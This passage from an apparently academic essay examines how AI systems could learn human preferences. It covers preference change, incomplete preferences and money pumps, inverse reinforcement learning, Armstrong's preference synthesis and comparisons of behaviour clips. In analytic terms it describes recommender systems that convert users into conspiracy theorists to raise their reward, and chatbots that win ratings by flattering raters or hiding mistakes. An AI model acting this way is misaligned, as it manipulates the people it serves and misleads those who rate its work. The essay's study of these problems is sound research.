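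The numbers also need a common unit, as they did for Ann and Ben. This is slightly easier for Derek because he can remember how much he used to want things, but his memory may be biased towards one side. It is also unclear how much past selves should count. Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who decides that he wants to spend his fiftieth birthday riding a roller coaster. If he would hate it at fifty, the boy's wish doesn't seem to count for much, although most people think that some past commitments, such as promises to a dead friend, should still count.

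I think the most serious difficulty concerns selves that the choice itself produces.

 

Suppose the assistant could turn Derek into someone who values an ordinary day at the office at 100. Derek now finds the idea appalling and rates that future at −20. If his present and future selves get equal weight, that future scores (−20 + 100)/2 = 40, far more than anything he actually wants. Pettigrew's weights can be set to discount a self produced in this way, but averaging doesn't determine which changes deserve a discount, so someone has to judge that separately.

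### Satisfying people by changing them

Changes in people's preferences matter most when a machine has a reason to cause them. Russell warns that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and he compares this to culture and propaganda, which have long made people comply with those in power. A machine could do this without intending any harm, because if its score depends on how satisfied people are, it can raise the score by changing what they want.

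Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, describe this with a modified reinforcement learning problem. The machine's actions can change the world and also the person's cognitive state, which covers their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can get different scores depending on the state the person is in.

Their main example concerns Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now never wants to see any. If he saw them, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want to see them all the time. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, because the present Bob scores it, but every later one is worth 100 to the new Bob. If doing nothing is worth 0, three rounds of conspiracy theories give

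−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

so a system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him whenever it plans at least three rounds ahead. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble this, because they usually score each moment by whether the user engages with what is on the screen at that moment.

An obvious remedy is to let a different Bob do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find a flaw in every one. Here are five of them:

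| Who scores the machine's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| The person at the end | It pays to convert Bob even if the machine plans only one step ahead |
| The person at the start | A Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist can never leave, and the machine pulls him back if he does |
| The person as he would have become without the machine | The machine can't help him to improve on that, and may still push Derek into poetry |
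| Every possible version of the person, each of whom must find the result no worse than inaction | In Bob's case, the machine does nothing |

Scoring by the person at the end resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can get high ratings by flattering the rater or hiding its mistakes. Carroll and colleagues say only that such behaviour is consistent with their analysis, and it could have other causes.

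Changing how far ahead the machine plans doesn't reliably help. A machine that planned only one or two rounds ahead would have no reason to convert Bob under the moment-by-moment rule. But a short-sighted system will keep offering clickbait, which gets a click today but makes the user trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system that plans further ahead will account for that loss and stop.

The mathematics also can't show which changes are bad. Every number in Bob's example can stay the same if the conspiracy theories are replaced with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves. Most people would object to the conversion but approve of the lessons, because they care about how the change comes about and whether it leaves the person better informed, which the rewards don't measure.

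These toy examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the machine knows every version of the person's preferences, and that it is clear what doing nothing would mean for the machine. Neither assumption holds for an assistant that someone uses all day. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences are changing without a theory of how to do it.

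Russell's films deal with part of the problem. Present Bob could watch a film in which the system turns him into a contented conspiracy theorist, and he would reject it. The film shows the later Bob's contentment, but only present Bob's preferences determine the choice. A film can also show how a change happens, so a viewer can prefer being persuaded by good arguments to being worn down. She can also prefer that her later self be free to overrule her. Carroll and colleagues admit that their reward functions can't express preferences of this kind directly, because those functions don't score changes from one reward function to another.

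However, this verdict depends on who the viewer is now, which changes over time. If the system converts Bob on Monday and consults him on Tuesday, he will choose the conspiracy film. A machine that always serves the current person therefore needs another reason not to change him first. It could avoid this problem by serving Bob as he was on some fixed date, but then it would ignore everything he learned afterwards.

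Two papers from July 2026 propose controlling the influence itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines alignment as measuring and governing how AI systems affect the formation of human preferences. It gives the example of people who become emotionally dependent on AI therapists and AI romantic partners. Designers would track how a person's preferences develop and limit the kinds of influence that undermine her agency or long-term interests. Monitoring this seems sensible, but someone still has to say what her long-term interests are, and people disagree about that as much as Derek's two selves do.

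*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations rather than single users. A system that personalises its answers tailors them to the preferences it last inferred, so it can miss changes in the user or in society. Its recommendations also influence users' behaviour, which it is later trained on. This feedback can make users more alike and serve them less well. Even a separate model for each person could then gradually lose the differences between people that it was meant to capture.

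## Whether rational preferences must rank every pair of options

Clara has watched films of two possible futures, one in which she works as an accountant and one in which she teaches skydiving. Russell allows her three answers: she prefers the accountant's life, prefers the instructor's, or is indifferent. Clara rejects all three. She doesn't prefer either life, but she wouldn't call them equally good, because each is better in ways that matter to her.

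Someone can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes a test for the difference in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). If someone is indifferent, any improvement to one option, however small, makes him prefer it, but incomparable options can stay incomparable after a small improvement. For example, a person choosing between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills is indifferent, and one more bill in either pot would make him prefer that pot. If he has no preference between a Fabergé egg and his long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't give him one. Picking one when forced to doesn't show that he is indifferent, because people can pick arbitrarily.

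### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have turned this test into an argument against completeness. Suppose Clara is considering three jobs:

- A: accountant on £40,500 a year
- A-minus: the same accounting job on £40,000
- B: skydiving instructor

The argument has four premises.

1. Clara prefers A to A-minus, because the pay is better and nothing else differs.
2. She doesn't prefer A-minus to B, or B to A-minus.
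3. She doesn't prefer A to B either, because £500 is too little to decide between such different lives.
4. If she prefers A to A-minus and is indifferent between A-minus and B, she must prefer A to B.

Suppose she were indifferent between A-minus and B. By the first and last premises, she would then prefer A to B, which contradicts the third premise. So she isn't indifferent, and by the second premise she prefers neither. A-minus and B are therefore incomparable for her, and her preferences are incomplete.

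A critic can reply that Clara has a preference but can't tell what it is. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, distinguishes this reply from several others. She discusses which option is better rather than which one somebody prefers, but her examples include accounting and skydiving, and the same replies apply to preferences. Some philosophers think that one career must be better or the two equally good, even if nobody can find out which. Some think that the careers can't be compared. Others think that the answer is indeterminate because "better" is vague. Chang proposes that the careers may be on a par, which means that they are comparable but neither better nor equally good. If she is right, Clara's answer needn't mean that the careers can't be compared, but a standard utility function still can't represent it.

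Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for Clara's indecision once she has seen the films. Harriet could be wrong about durian because she had never tasted it, whereas Clara has had a virtual experience of both lives. Clara might need more time to think, but if no amount of watching and thinking would lead her to pick one, then on Russell's definition she has no hidden preference.

Vagueness is a more serious objection. A man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair isn't, but for some men in between, "he is bald" seems neither true nor false. Likewise, if the accounting salary kept rising, Clara would eventually prefer accounting, but it's hard to believe that one particular pound would make the difference. At £40,500 it may be neither true nor false that she prefers accounting, in which case the third premise isn't true. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*,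 objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Gustafsson (2013) rejects Espinoza's version of the objection but agrees that the argument fails, because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate.

Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but she points out that hard choices differ from borderline cases of baldness. We can settle by stipulation whether to call a man bald, and then no question remains. If Clara stipulated that "better" applies to skydiving, she would still have to work out which career to choose. That seems right, although a defender of vagueness could say that the question stays open only because so much depends on the answer.

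This dispute makes little difference to whether Clara has a utility function. If her preferences are indeterminate, no single function represents them correctly. But some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, Clara might have a complete ordering, but neither she nor a machine could find out what it is.

### Several utility functions at once

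We can still represent Clara's preferences with numbers by using more than one utility function. Boot (2009) gives the example of choosing between a better-paid career and one with a more pleasant working environment. Suppose Clara cares only about pay and enjoyment, and pay scores one point for every £5,000. She thinks pay should count for between 40% and 60% of the total, but can't be more exact.

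| | Pay | Enjoyment | Total if pay counts for 40% | Total if pay counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accountant on £40,500 | 8.1 | 2 | 4.44 | 5.66 |
| A-minus: accountant on £40,000 | 8 | 2 | 4.40 | 5.60 |
| B: skydiving instructor | 4 | 7 | 5.80 | 5.20 |

A beats A-minus in both of the last two columns, so Clara prefers A. Skydiving beats both accounting jobs when pay counts for 40% and loses to both when it counts for 60%, so she has no preference between skydiving and either of them. If accounting paid more than £57,500, it would win in both columns and she would prefer it to skydiving.

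In general, if u₁, u₂ and so on are the functions in the set, a person prefers X to Y when

uᵢ(X) ≥ uᵢ(Y) for every i, and uᵢ(X) > uᵢ(Y) for at least one i.

If all the functions give X and Y equal values, she is indifferent. If some favour X and others favour Y, the options are incomparable. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial ordering. In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that even incomplete preferences over lotteries can be represented this way, using expected utilities, if they satisfy versions of the other von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

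Another method is to keep the two scores as a list, or vector, and say that Clara prefers one job to another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had this kind of list in mind when they mentioned doing without completeness. This method leaves more pairs unranked, because no salary could make accounting preferable to a more enjoyable job.

A set of utility functions also fits the vagueness view, since each weighting can stand for one way of making "prefers" precise. The weakness of this model is that its range of weightings has exact endpoints. Clara is no more likely to know that pay should count for at least 40% than that it should count for exactly half.

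### Swapping jobs and losing money

Incomplete preferences might be possible but irrational. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that they are irrational because someone can exploit a person who has them. He doesn't require a person to have already compared every pair of options. She only has to be disposed to rank any two if she did compare them.

Suppose Clara has a contract for A, the accounting job on £40,500, and knows from the start that an agency will offer her two swaps. The first is A for B, the skydiving job. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may well agree. The second is B for A-minus. She doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so she may agree again. If she does, she ends up with the job she started with, on £500 a year less.

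Economists and philosophers call such a scheme a money pump. This one is unreliable because Clara's preferences don't require her to accept either swap. She might stop at skydiving, and then the agency would only have exchanged one job for another. Gustafsson agrees that the scheme isn't a plausible way to exploit anyone, but he uses it to derive a principle about caution.

He assumes that it's irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, so Clara must make a mistake if she accepts both swaps. The second swap can't be the mistake, because A is no longer available by then and she has no preference between the jobs that are. The mistake must therefore be the first swap. He also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person does later, so the first swap is a mistake even if she stops at skydiving. In general, Clara shouldn't give up an option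 if doing so might leave her with a worse version of it and can't get her anything she prefers to it.

This caution protects her from the two swaps, but an agency can take advantage of it. Suppose Clara again has the contract for £40,500, and knows that the agency will make up to four offers, stopping when she accepts one:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accountant on £40,000 | Offer 2 |
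| 2 | Accountant on £39,500 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Skydiving instructor on full pay | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Skydiving instructor on £500 less | Accountant on £40,500 |

Suppose that Clara finds every accounting job in the table incomparable with both skydiving jobs. She plans ahead by starting with the last offer and working backwards:

- At offer 4, she has no preference between accounting on £40,500 and skydiving on reduced pay, so she might take either.
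- At offer 3, declining might therefore leave her skydiving on reduced pay, and it can't get her anything she prefers to skydiving on full pay. She accepts.
- At offer 2, she is in effect choosing between accounting on £39,500 and skydiving on full pay, so she might take either.
- At offer 1, declining might leave her with £39,500, and it can't get her anything she prefers to accounting on £40,000. She accepts.

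She loses £500 a year, although she could have kept her original contract by declining every offer. This time, if Gustafsson's principles are right, she has no rational alternative.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley thinks Clara can escape by adopting a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. In the first scheme, after giving up accounting on £40,500 for skydiving, she would refuse to swap skydiving for accounting on £40,000. She gives up nothing by refusing, because she doesn't prefer that job to skydiving.

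Thornley proves that the policy never makes Clara act against a preference if her preferences are transitive and she foresees the offers. Suppose she gives up A and then has to choose between X and Y, and the policy rules out X because she likes it less than A. This would go against a preference only if she preferred X to Y. She would then also prefer A to Y, so both options would be worse than A. She would have foreseen this and kept A.

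This policy applies only once she has turned something down, so it doesn't stop her from accepting the first of the four offers. Thornley has also proposed a broader rule that does. Under it, Clara should compare whole plans, reject any plan whose result she likes less than that of another available plan, and choose freely among the rest. In the four-offer scheme, this excludes accounting at £40,000 or £39,500, since she could keep £40,500, and skydiving at reduced pay, since she could have full pay. She then ends up with either her original job or the skydiving job at full pay, and has lost nothing.

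Gustafsson's argument depends on the principle that only the options still open should affect whether a choice is rational, which rules out such policies. On this view, once Clara has given up accounting on £40,500, that salary is a sunk cost and shouldn't influence her. The principle is persuasive when following it means choosing what one now prefers. Maurice, whose preferences are circular, could stick to a plan only by refusing a swap he wanted at some point. Clara, however, would only be using her memory to choose when her preferences don't settle the matter, and it's hard to see why that would be irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise conclude that cases like this give strong reason to doubt Gustafsson's principle, and that rationality doesn't require completeness.

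Thornley asks whether advanced machines will have complete preferences, not whether rationality requires them. AI safety researchers have often written that "coherence theorems" show that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will suffer needless losses. Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses, and money-pump arguments rely on further assumptions that a machine may not satisfy. He adds that Gustafsson assumes completeness when arguing for transitivity, independence and continuity. But Gustafsson doesn't assume it when arguing against circular preferences, so Maurice can't use Clara's case to defend himself.

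Clara's preferences do cause trouble when she has to choose between lotteries. It sounds reasonable for her to prefer one lottery to another if it might turn out better and can't turn out worse. But suppose the same coin toss decides both of these lotteries:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Skydiving, £500 less | Accounting, £500 more |
| Second lottery | Accounting, £500 less | Skydiving, £500 more |

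By that rule, she should prefer ordinary skydiving to the first lottery, because heads would bring reduced pay and tails a job she can't compare with skydiving. For similar reasons, she should prefer the first lottery to ordinary accounting, ordinary accounting to the second lottery, and the second lottery to ordinary skydiving. Her preferences would then be circular, so she has to give up the rule. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that plausible decision theories for incomplete preferences will violate transitivity even if they adopt only a weaker principle, which forbids dispreferring an option that never does worse. The paper treats the resulting money pump as more serious than the one against completeness.

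### Whether the gaps would close

Following Thornley's policy might gradually give Clara complete preferences, or at least make her behave as if she had them. After giving up an accounting job paying £40,500 for skydiving, she refuses to return to accounting for £40,000, as if she preferred skydiving to the lower-paid job. More choices would produce more such rankings. Thornley replies that Clara might take a very long time to fill every gap in her preferences, or might never do so. Her behaviour can also show that gaps remain. She might swap accounting for skydiving, swap back, and then refuse to swap again for skydiving with slightly higher pay. Someone with complete preferences who willingly made the first two swaps must be indifferent between the jobs, and would therefore accept the better-paid skydiving job.

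The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen argues that an agent with incomplete preferences does better by committing itself in advance to choices that fill the gaps. His example is about a machine, but it works equally well for Clara. Suppose she will soon receive an accounting offer, with a 90% chance that it pays £40,500 and a 10% chance that it pays £40,000. She can always choose skydiving instead. Since she has no preference either way, she plans to toss a coin when the offer comes. But she could instead commit herself to choosing skydiving whenever the accounting offer is £40,000, and four times out of nine when it is £40,500. Her chance of becoming an instructor would then be

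0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5,

exactly what it was with the coin.

| Result | Tossing a coin | Keeping the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant on £40,500 | 45% | 50% |
| Accountant on £40,000 | 5% | 0% |
| Skydiving instructor | 50% | 50% |

The commitment is clearly better, because it replaces a 5% chance of the lower accounting salary with a 5% chance of the higher one. But if Clara keeps it, she will behave exactly like someone with complete preferences who prefers skydiving to accounting on £40,000 and is indifferent between skydiving and accounting on £40,500.

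Gillen also claimed at first that an agent following Thornley's broader rule would pay to have its preferences completed. He withdrew this claim after realising he had misread the rule. He still thought the rule amounts to choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it, so that the agent behaves as though its preferences were complete.

Gillen's example gives Clara a good reason not to toss coins, but it doesn't show that she had a complete ordering all along. She could equally well plan to take accounting whatever it pays, or to take skydiving whatever accounting pays. She doesn't prefer Gillen's plan to either of these, and each of the three matches a different complete ordering. An observer who saw her carry out one plan could assign her a utility function, but that function wouldn't show what she preferred before she chose the plan.

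However, Clara may not keep the gaps in her preferences. The usual reason for keeping one's preferences is that new ones might lead to choices one now likes less, and Thornley admits that this reason doesn't clearly apply to gaps. If Clara came to prefer skydiving to accounting, she would choose skydiving, which she doesn't now consider worse.

### The values behind a preference

Clara's difficulty comes from valuing both security and adventure without knowing how to trade one off against the other, and the numbers don't represent this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that values and reasons like these are more basic than preferences, and that AI researchers have mostly ignored them. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment, which combines four ideas: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents must maximise expected utility, that a machine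 serves one person by satisfying her preferences, and that it serves many people by satisfying their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept, because a preference only ranks one option above another. Honesty, beauty and health are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps, in which a person evaluates the options according to each value that matters, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The second step can fail. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may fully understand both options and still be unable to say which is better.

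A utility number also doesn't show why someone has a preference, so we can't predict from the number alone how the preference will change when circumstances do. Suppose two nurses both give a job at the local hospital a utility of 8 and a job at a private clinic a utility of 5. One wants to treat poor patients, and the other wants a short walk to work. If the hospital moves across town, the first nurse will probably still want to work there, but the second may not.

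A designer could make values the inputs to a utility function, giving one weight to helping poor patients and another to a short walk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is an improvement, but not enough. The designer would still be assuming that people can always trade their values off against each other, and the function wouldn't explain why a particular trade-off was right. Some values are also hard to treat as simple features. For example, judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what is already known in its field.

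Defenders of Russell can reply that a choice between whole futures takes all this into account. When the nurses watch their films, they see the patients, the walk to work and everything else they care about. Each nurse uses her values to reach a verdict, which is her preference. The definition doesn't need to mention her reasons, just as a definition of a court's verdict needn't list the evidence. The definition's thinness may even be an advantage, because people who reason in very different ways can all have preferences in this sense.

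This is a good defence of the definition, but anyone who has to predict the verdicts still needs the reasons. A list of comparisons between complete futures would be far too long to store, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it would also give little guidance about new choices. The nurses' reasons are much shorter and would help predict choices the list left out.

The defence also fails when a person's reasons don't settle which option is better. Clara has considered everything in both films and still has no verdict, so a function that gives one of her futures a higher number adds a ranking that doesn't come from her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about AI systems that treat such numbers as correct and steer people towards particular careers before those people have formed a preference.

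They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. Designers would then not have to find a utility function for Clara. However, an assistant helping her choose a career would still need to know what she cares about, and people may disagree about how far a good assistant should go in helping her decide.

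## Inferring preferences over futures from behaviour

A machine that helps Clara choose a career has to infer her preferences from what she says and does, because it can't show her two complete futures and ask which she prefers. The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Russell introduced in 2000. It starts from behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for behaviour that earns them. If Harriet regularly drives an extra mile to avoid a school at closing time, rewards based only on travel time explain her route badly, and rewards that also include danger to children explain it well. A program that has found suitable rewards can use them to plan journeys it has never seen her make. Most versions assume that people choose the best option, or that they choose it "noisily", with the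 probability of an option proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Under the noisy assumption, Harriet would choose an option worth one unit more than its rival about 2.7 times as often. Russell also counts requests, an offended silence after a question, and everything people have ever written or filmed as behaviour.

### Telling wants from mistakes

Many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose that every evening Ben means to eat one biscuit but finishes the packet. A program that allows only for random mistakes will infer that he wants the whole packet. Avoiding this error requires a model of both what Ben wants and how his behaviour departs from it.

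In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a program could learn both what a person wants and how she acts on it. They describe her by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her foresight, biases and bad habits. A pair fits the person if p(R) is exactly what she does. To make the task easier, they assume the program has an accurate model of the world and can already predict what she would do in any situation, so observing her would give it no new information.

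Suppose Harriet takes an umbrella when it looks like rain and leaves it at home otherwise. Here are four explanations that fit:

| What Harriet wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To stay dry without carrying an umbrella for nothing | Well |
| To get soaked, and to carry umbrellas on dry days | As badly as possible, so that she always does what she wants least |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore her wants |
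| In each situation, only to do the thing she does | One step at a time, and perfectly |

The third planner ignores the reward function, so it can be paired with any reward function. Harriet's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any possibility about what she wants. Whatever the machine does on her behalf, its shortfall will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

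When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, but this doesn't help us choose between the explanations of Harriet's behaviour. The second explanation can be made from the first by reversing both the wants and the planning, which takes only a few extra symbols. The third and fourth consist of Harriet's behaviour and a short piece of code around it. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these two.

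The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify how far each of Harriet's actions falls short of the best one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to separate what the chocolate was worth to them from what the digits added to each price, which can't be determined from the prices alone.

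Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer. They support this by pointing out how much people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, for example, and some people change their minds about Allais's choices after hearing an argument. They do prove that the bad explanations are nearly as simple as any, provided that the programming language isn't contrived to favour a particular explanation. (Someone could invent a language in which the true account of Harriet is a single symbol.) Even if the conjecture is false, the second row is a problem, because a machine that accepted it would try to get Harriet soaked.

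Still, people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they didn't get from observation. A machine would need some of these too, and its designers would have to supply them.

### Kasparov and the lump of coal

Garry Kasparov was world chess champion, and he celebrated when he won and was angry with himself when he lost. Russell admits that all this is logically consistent with Kasparov wanting to lose every game. He would have to reason so perversely that he kept playing excellent moves, and shake his fists in triumph when he was miserable.

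Russell isn't worried by this possibility because he thinks it would make the word "preference" meaningless. It would make no sense to say that a chess player wants to win if he resigns whenever he could checkmate in one move. If someone always takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, it would be "just daft" to say that he prefers coal but is too stupid to choose it. Russell proposes an assumption of minimal rationality: when a choice is obvious, people will generally make the obvious choice. An observer can infer preferences from those choices and use them to interpret harder ones. When Lee Sedol lost at Go to the program AlphaGo, an observer who took him to be perfectly rational would have had to conclude that he wanted to lose. Someone who had seen him take easy wins could conclude instead that he wanted to win but couldn't calculate the winning moves.

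Russell says he and Armstrong don't radically disagree and the difference may be one of emphasis, which seems right. Minimal rationality is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine needs, and no amount of watching Kasparov could establish it. Russell argues that it is uncontroversial because anyone who understands the word "preference" already accepts it.

The assumption rules out the Harriet who wants to get soaked, because she passes up every obvious chance to do so. Russell's point about the $1,000 also rules out the Harriet who wants nothing, since someone who reliably takes the money counts as preferring it. Neither rules out the Harriet in the last row of the table, who wants only to do whatever she does and so makes the obvious choice every time. To exclude her, the designer must also assume that preferences are mostly about what happens and that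 they carry over from one situation to the next, which hardly anyone would dispute.

It is harder to say which choices are obvious. Lighting a cigarette takes no calculation, yet many smokers wish they didn't smoke. Russell lists weakness of will and loss of temper among people's departures from rationality, so he can't treat every easy choice as evidence of a preference. Someone has to judge whether lighting the cigarette shows a preference or a lapse, because the assumption of minimal rationality doesn't settle it.

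An observer also has to know which options a person was considering. During the interview, Russell could have traded shares on his phone or set fire to the building for the insurance money. His staying doesn't show that he had compared talking with arson and preferred talking. He was there because he had agreed to the interview, and he had agreed because he had written a book. He thinks such layers of commitments are the biggest departure from perfect rationality, because they reduce an impossible decision about the rest of time to a choice about what to say next. A machine that didn't account for these commitments would misinterpret his behaviour.

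Russell's reply shows that behaviour can reveal a good deal about preferences if the designer makes some modest assumptions. Behaviour doesn't yield a complete ranking of futures, though. The obvious choices are mostly between things like money and coal, and Clara's choice between accounting and skydiving isn't obvious.

### Building a utility function from fragments

Armstrong responds to the impossibility result by looking beyond behaviour. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he locates preferences in people's internal models, the mental pictures in which they label outcomes as good or bad. When someone lies in court or praises a dreadful meal out of politeness, what she says differs from what she pictures, and Armstrong infers her preferences from the picture. The impossibility result doesn't apply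 here, because two people who behave identically may be thinking different things. But he still assumes that preferences are found in these pictures.

Each picture covers very little. Someone may compare going to the cinema with a friend to going alone, and not consider the rest of the universe. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. To rank complete futures, a program would have to collect many partial preferences, estimate how strongly the person holds each one, and extend them to situations she has never thought about. Her reluctance to walk down a dark alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. The program would then combine the results into one utility function. It would also account for her meta-preferences, or preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

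The method of combination affects the answer. Armstrong's default is to add up preferences about the world, but to combine preferences about the kind of person one is in such a way that none of them suffers too much. Suppose Ann wants to be honest and wants to be brave, and two futures score as follows:

| | Honesty | Courage | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One future | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
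| Another future | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Adding the two scores favours the future in which Ann is very honest and a coward. Taking the lower score, a cruder version of what Armstrong has in mind, favours the one in which she is moderately honest and moderately brave. If Ann has a firm view about how to combine the scores, it can override the designer's default. Otherwise, the default determines which future ranks higher. Armstrong is open about this. He wants a procedure that always reaches an answer and respects as many of the person's preferences as possible, and he doesn't claim that it uncovers a function that already existed.

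He aims for a utility function because he wants something that won't drift in directions nobody can control, and he thinks agents without one lose value pointlessly. Thornley's arguments about incomplete preferences cast doubt on the second reason.

Armstrong thinks preferences that conflict, change or can be manipulated are relatively easy to deal with. He is more worried that people have no preferences about situations they have never considered. Suppose a country elects a dubious leader who starts to behave like a dictator. People who believe both in resisting tyranny and in accepting election results could see him as a tyrant or as a legitimate leader, and may have no settled view about which he is. Armstrong concludes that we should avoid futures so strange that our moral categories break down, though he doesn't object to enormous changes that leave those categories intact.

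He has since worked on how to extend concepts when the theory behind them fails. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on a podcast about alignment research, he compares the problem with how relativity changed the concept of energy in physics. Physicists could still see the continuity between the old concept and the new one. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because physicists could test the new concept against measurements, but no measurement shows whether someone has extended "tyranny" correctly.

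Armstrong's project has attracted several objections. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* is sympathetic, but likens its doubts to the "bitter lesson" of AI research. This is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with plenty of computing power have usually beaten methods that build in researchers' own understanding of a problem. Armstrong's categories and default rules look like the second kind. He can reply that his theorem shows designers must build in something, so the remaining disagreement is about how much.

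A second objection concerns the step in which a program extends partial preferences to every possible future. Many people think it is good that happy conscious beings exist. To apply that preference everywhere, a program would have to identify which physical systems are conscious, which ordinary machine learning can't do. Armstrong would handle this at an earlier stage, when the program works out what a person's concepts refer to, but the problem is just as hard there. People might also reject the finished function simply because a machine told them it was what they really wanted.

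### Whether there was anything to find

Charlie Steiner, in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, a series of short posts, urges people who work on alignment to talk less about "the human's utility function". He argues that a person is a collection of atoms with no built-in utility function. We attribute preferences to a person when we describe those atoms as an agent with goals, which we do because the description is useful. The same person can be usefully described in several ways, and these descriptions can imply different preferences.

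Ben's biscuit eating can be modelled in several ways. One model describes a man who prefers to finish the packet. Another describes a man who prefers to eat one biscuit but has a weak will. A third describes two Bens with different preferences, one who does the shopping and one who sits in front of the television. All three can predict exactly the same behaviour, but a machine using the first would buy more biscuits, one using the second would hide them, and one using the third would look for a compromise. On Steiner's view, once the designer has chosen a way of modelling Ben, there are no further "actual preferences" against which to check the result. The designer can instead try to model people as they would want to be modelled.

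One objection is that some function, however complicated, must capture what Ben would do in every situation. But under such a function the empty packet would be a success, just as Harriet's lost chess game was under hers, and Ben may not agree.

On Steiner's view, a machine can be wrong about Ben even if there is nothing else to check its answer against, because Ben has his own standards for judging a description of himself. If a model implied that he wanted to choke on a biscuit, he would reject it, and so would everyone who knew him.

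Russell's two films offer another check, because what Ben would say after watching them doesn't depend on how anyone models him. If he would pick the same future whatever the day, the order of the films or the wording of the question, every sensible model of him should give the same result, and we can reasonably say that a machine that predicts his answer has found a preference. If he instead constructs his preference when asked, his answer depends on the question, and Steiner's argument applies fully. The utility function the machine infers for Ben then includes some of the designer's choices.

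### Clips in place of futures

Most designers who train machines on human judgements use a less ambitious method than Armstrong's synthesis. They show people two short pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. In work on simulated robots and video games, these are often clips of a few seconds. For chatbots, they are usually two answers to the same prompt. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) explain in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people are shown short pieces because an endless future contains too much for a person to take in.

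To learn from the comparisons, a program needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. It usually gives each clip a score S and assumes that

P(the judge prefers clip 1 to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂)).

The probability is one half if the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the first clip's lead grows. The program adjusts its reward function to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The preferences it infers therefore depend on what the score includes.

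The most common score, known as the partial return, is the sum of the rewards inside the clip. This assumes that rewards add up, which the earlier example of the diner who likes variety gives us reason to doubt. It also assumes that the judge ignores whatever happens after the clip ends.

To see why that matters, take a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal, where the game ends. The vehicle starts five moves from the goal. Two clips show what it might do in its first three moves, and no coins remain to be collected afterwards:

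| | Points inside the clip | Most it can still earn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A: away from the goal, picking up two coins | −3 + 2 = −1 | 50 − 8 = 42 | 41 |
| Clip B: straight towards the goal | −3 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 45 |

A leads by 2 on the points inside the clips, so the formula gives an 88% chance that the judge picks A. B leads by 4 on the totals, so the formula gives a 98% chance that she picks B. Most people who understood the game would surely pick B, because the vehicle is nearly there.

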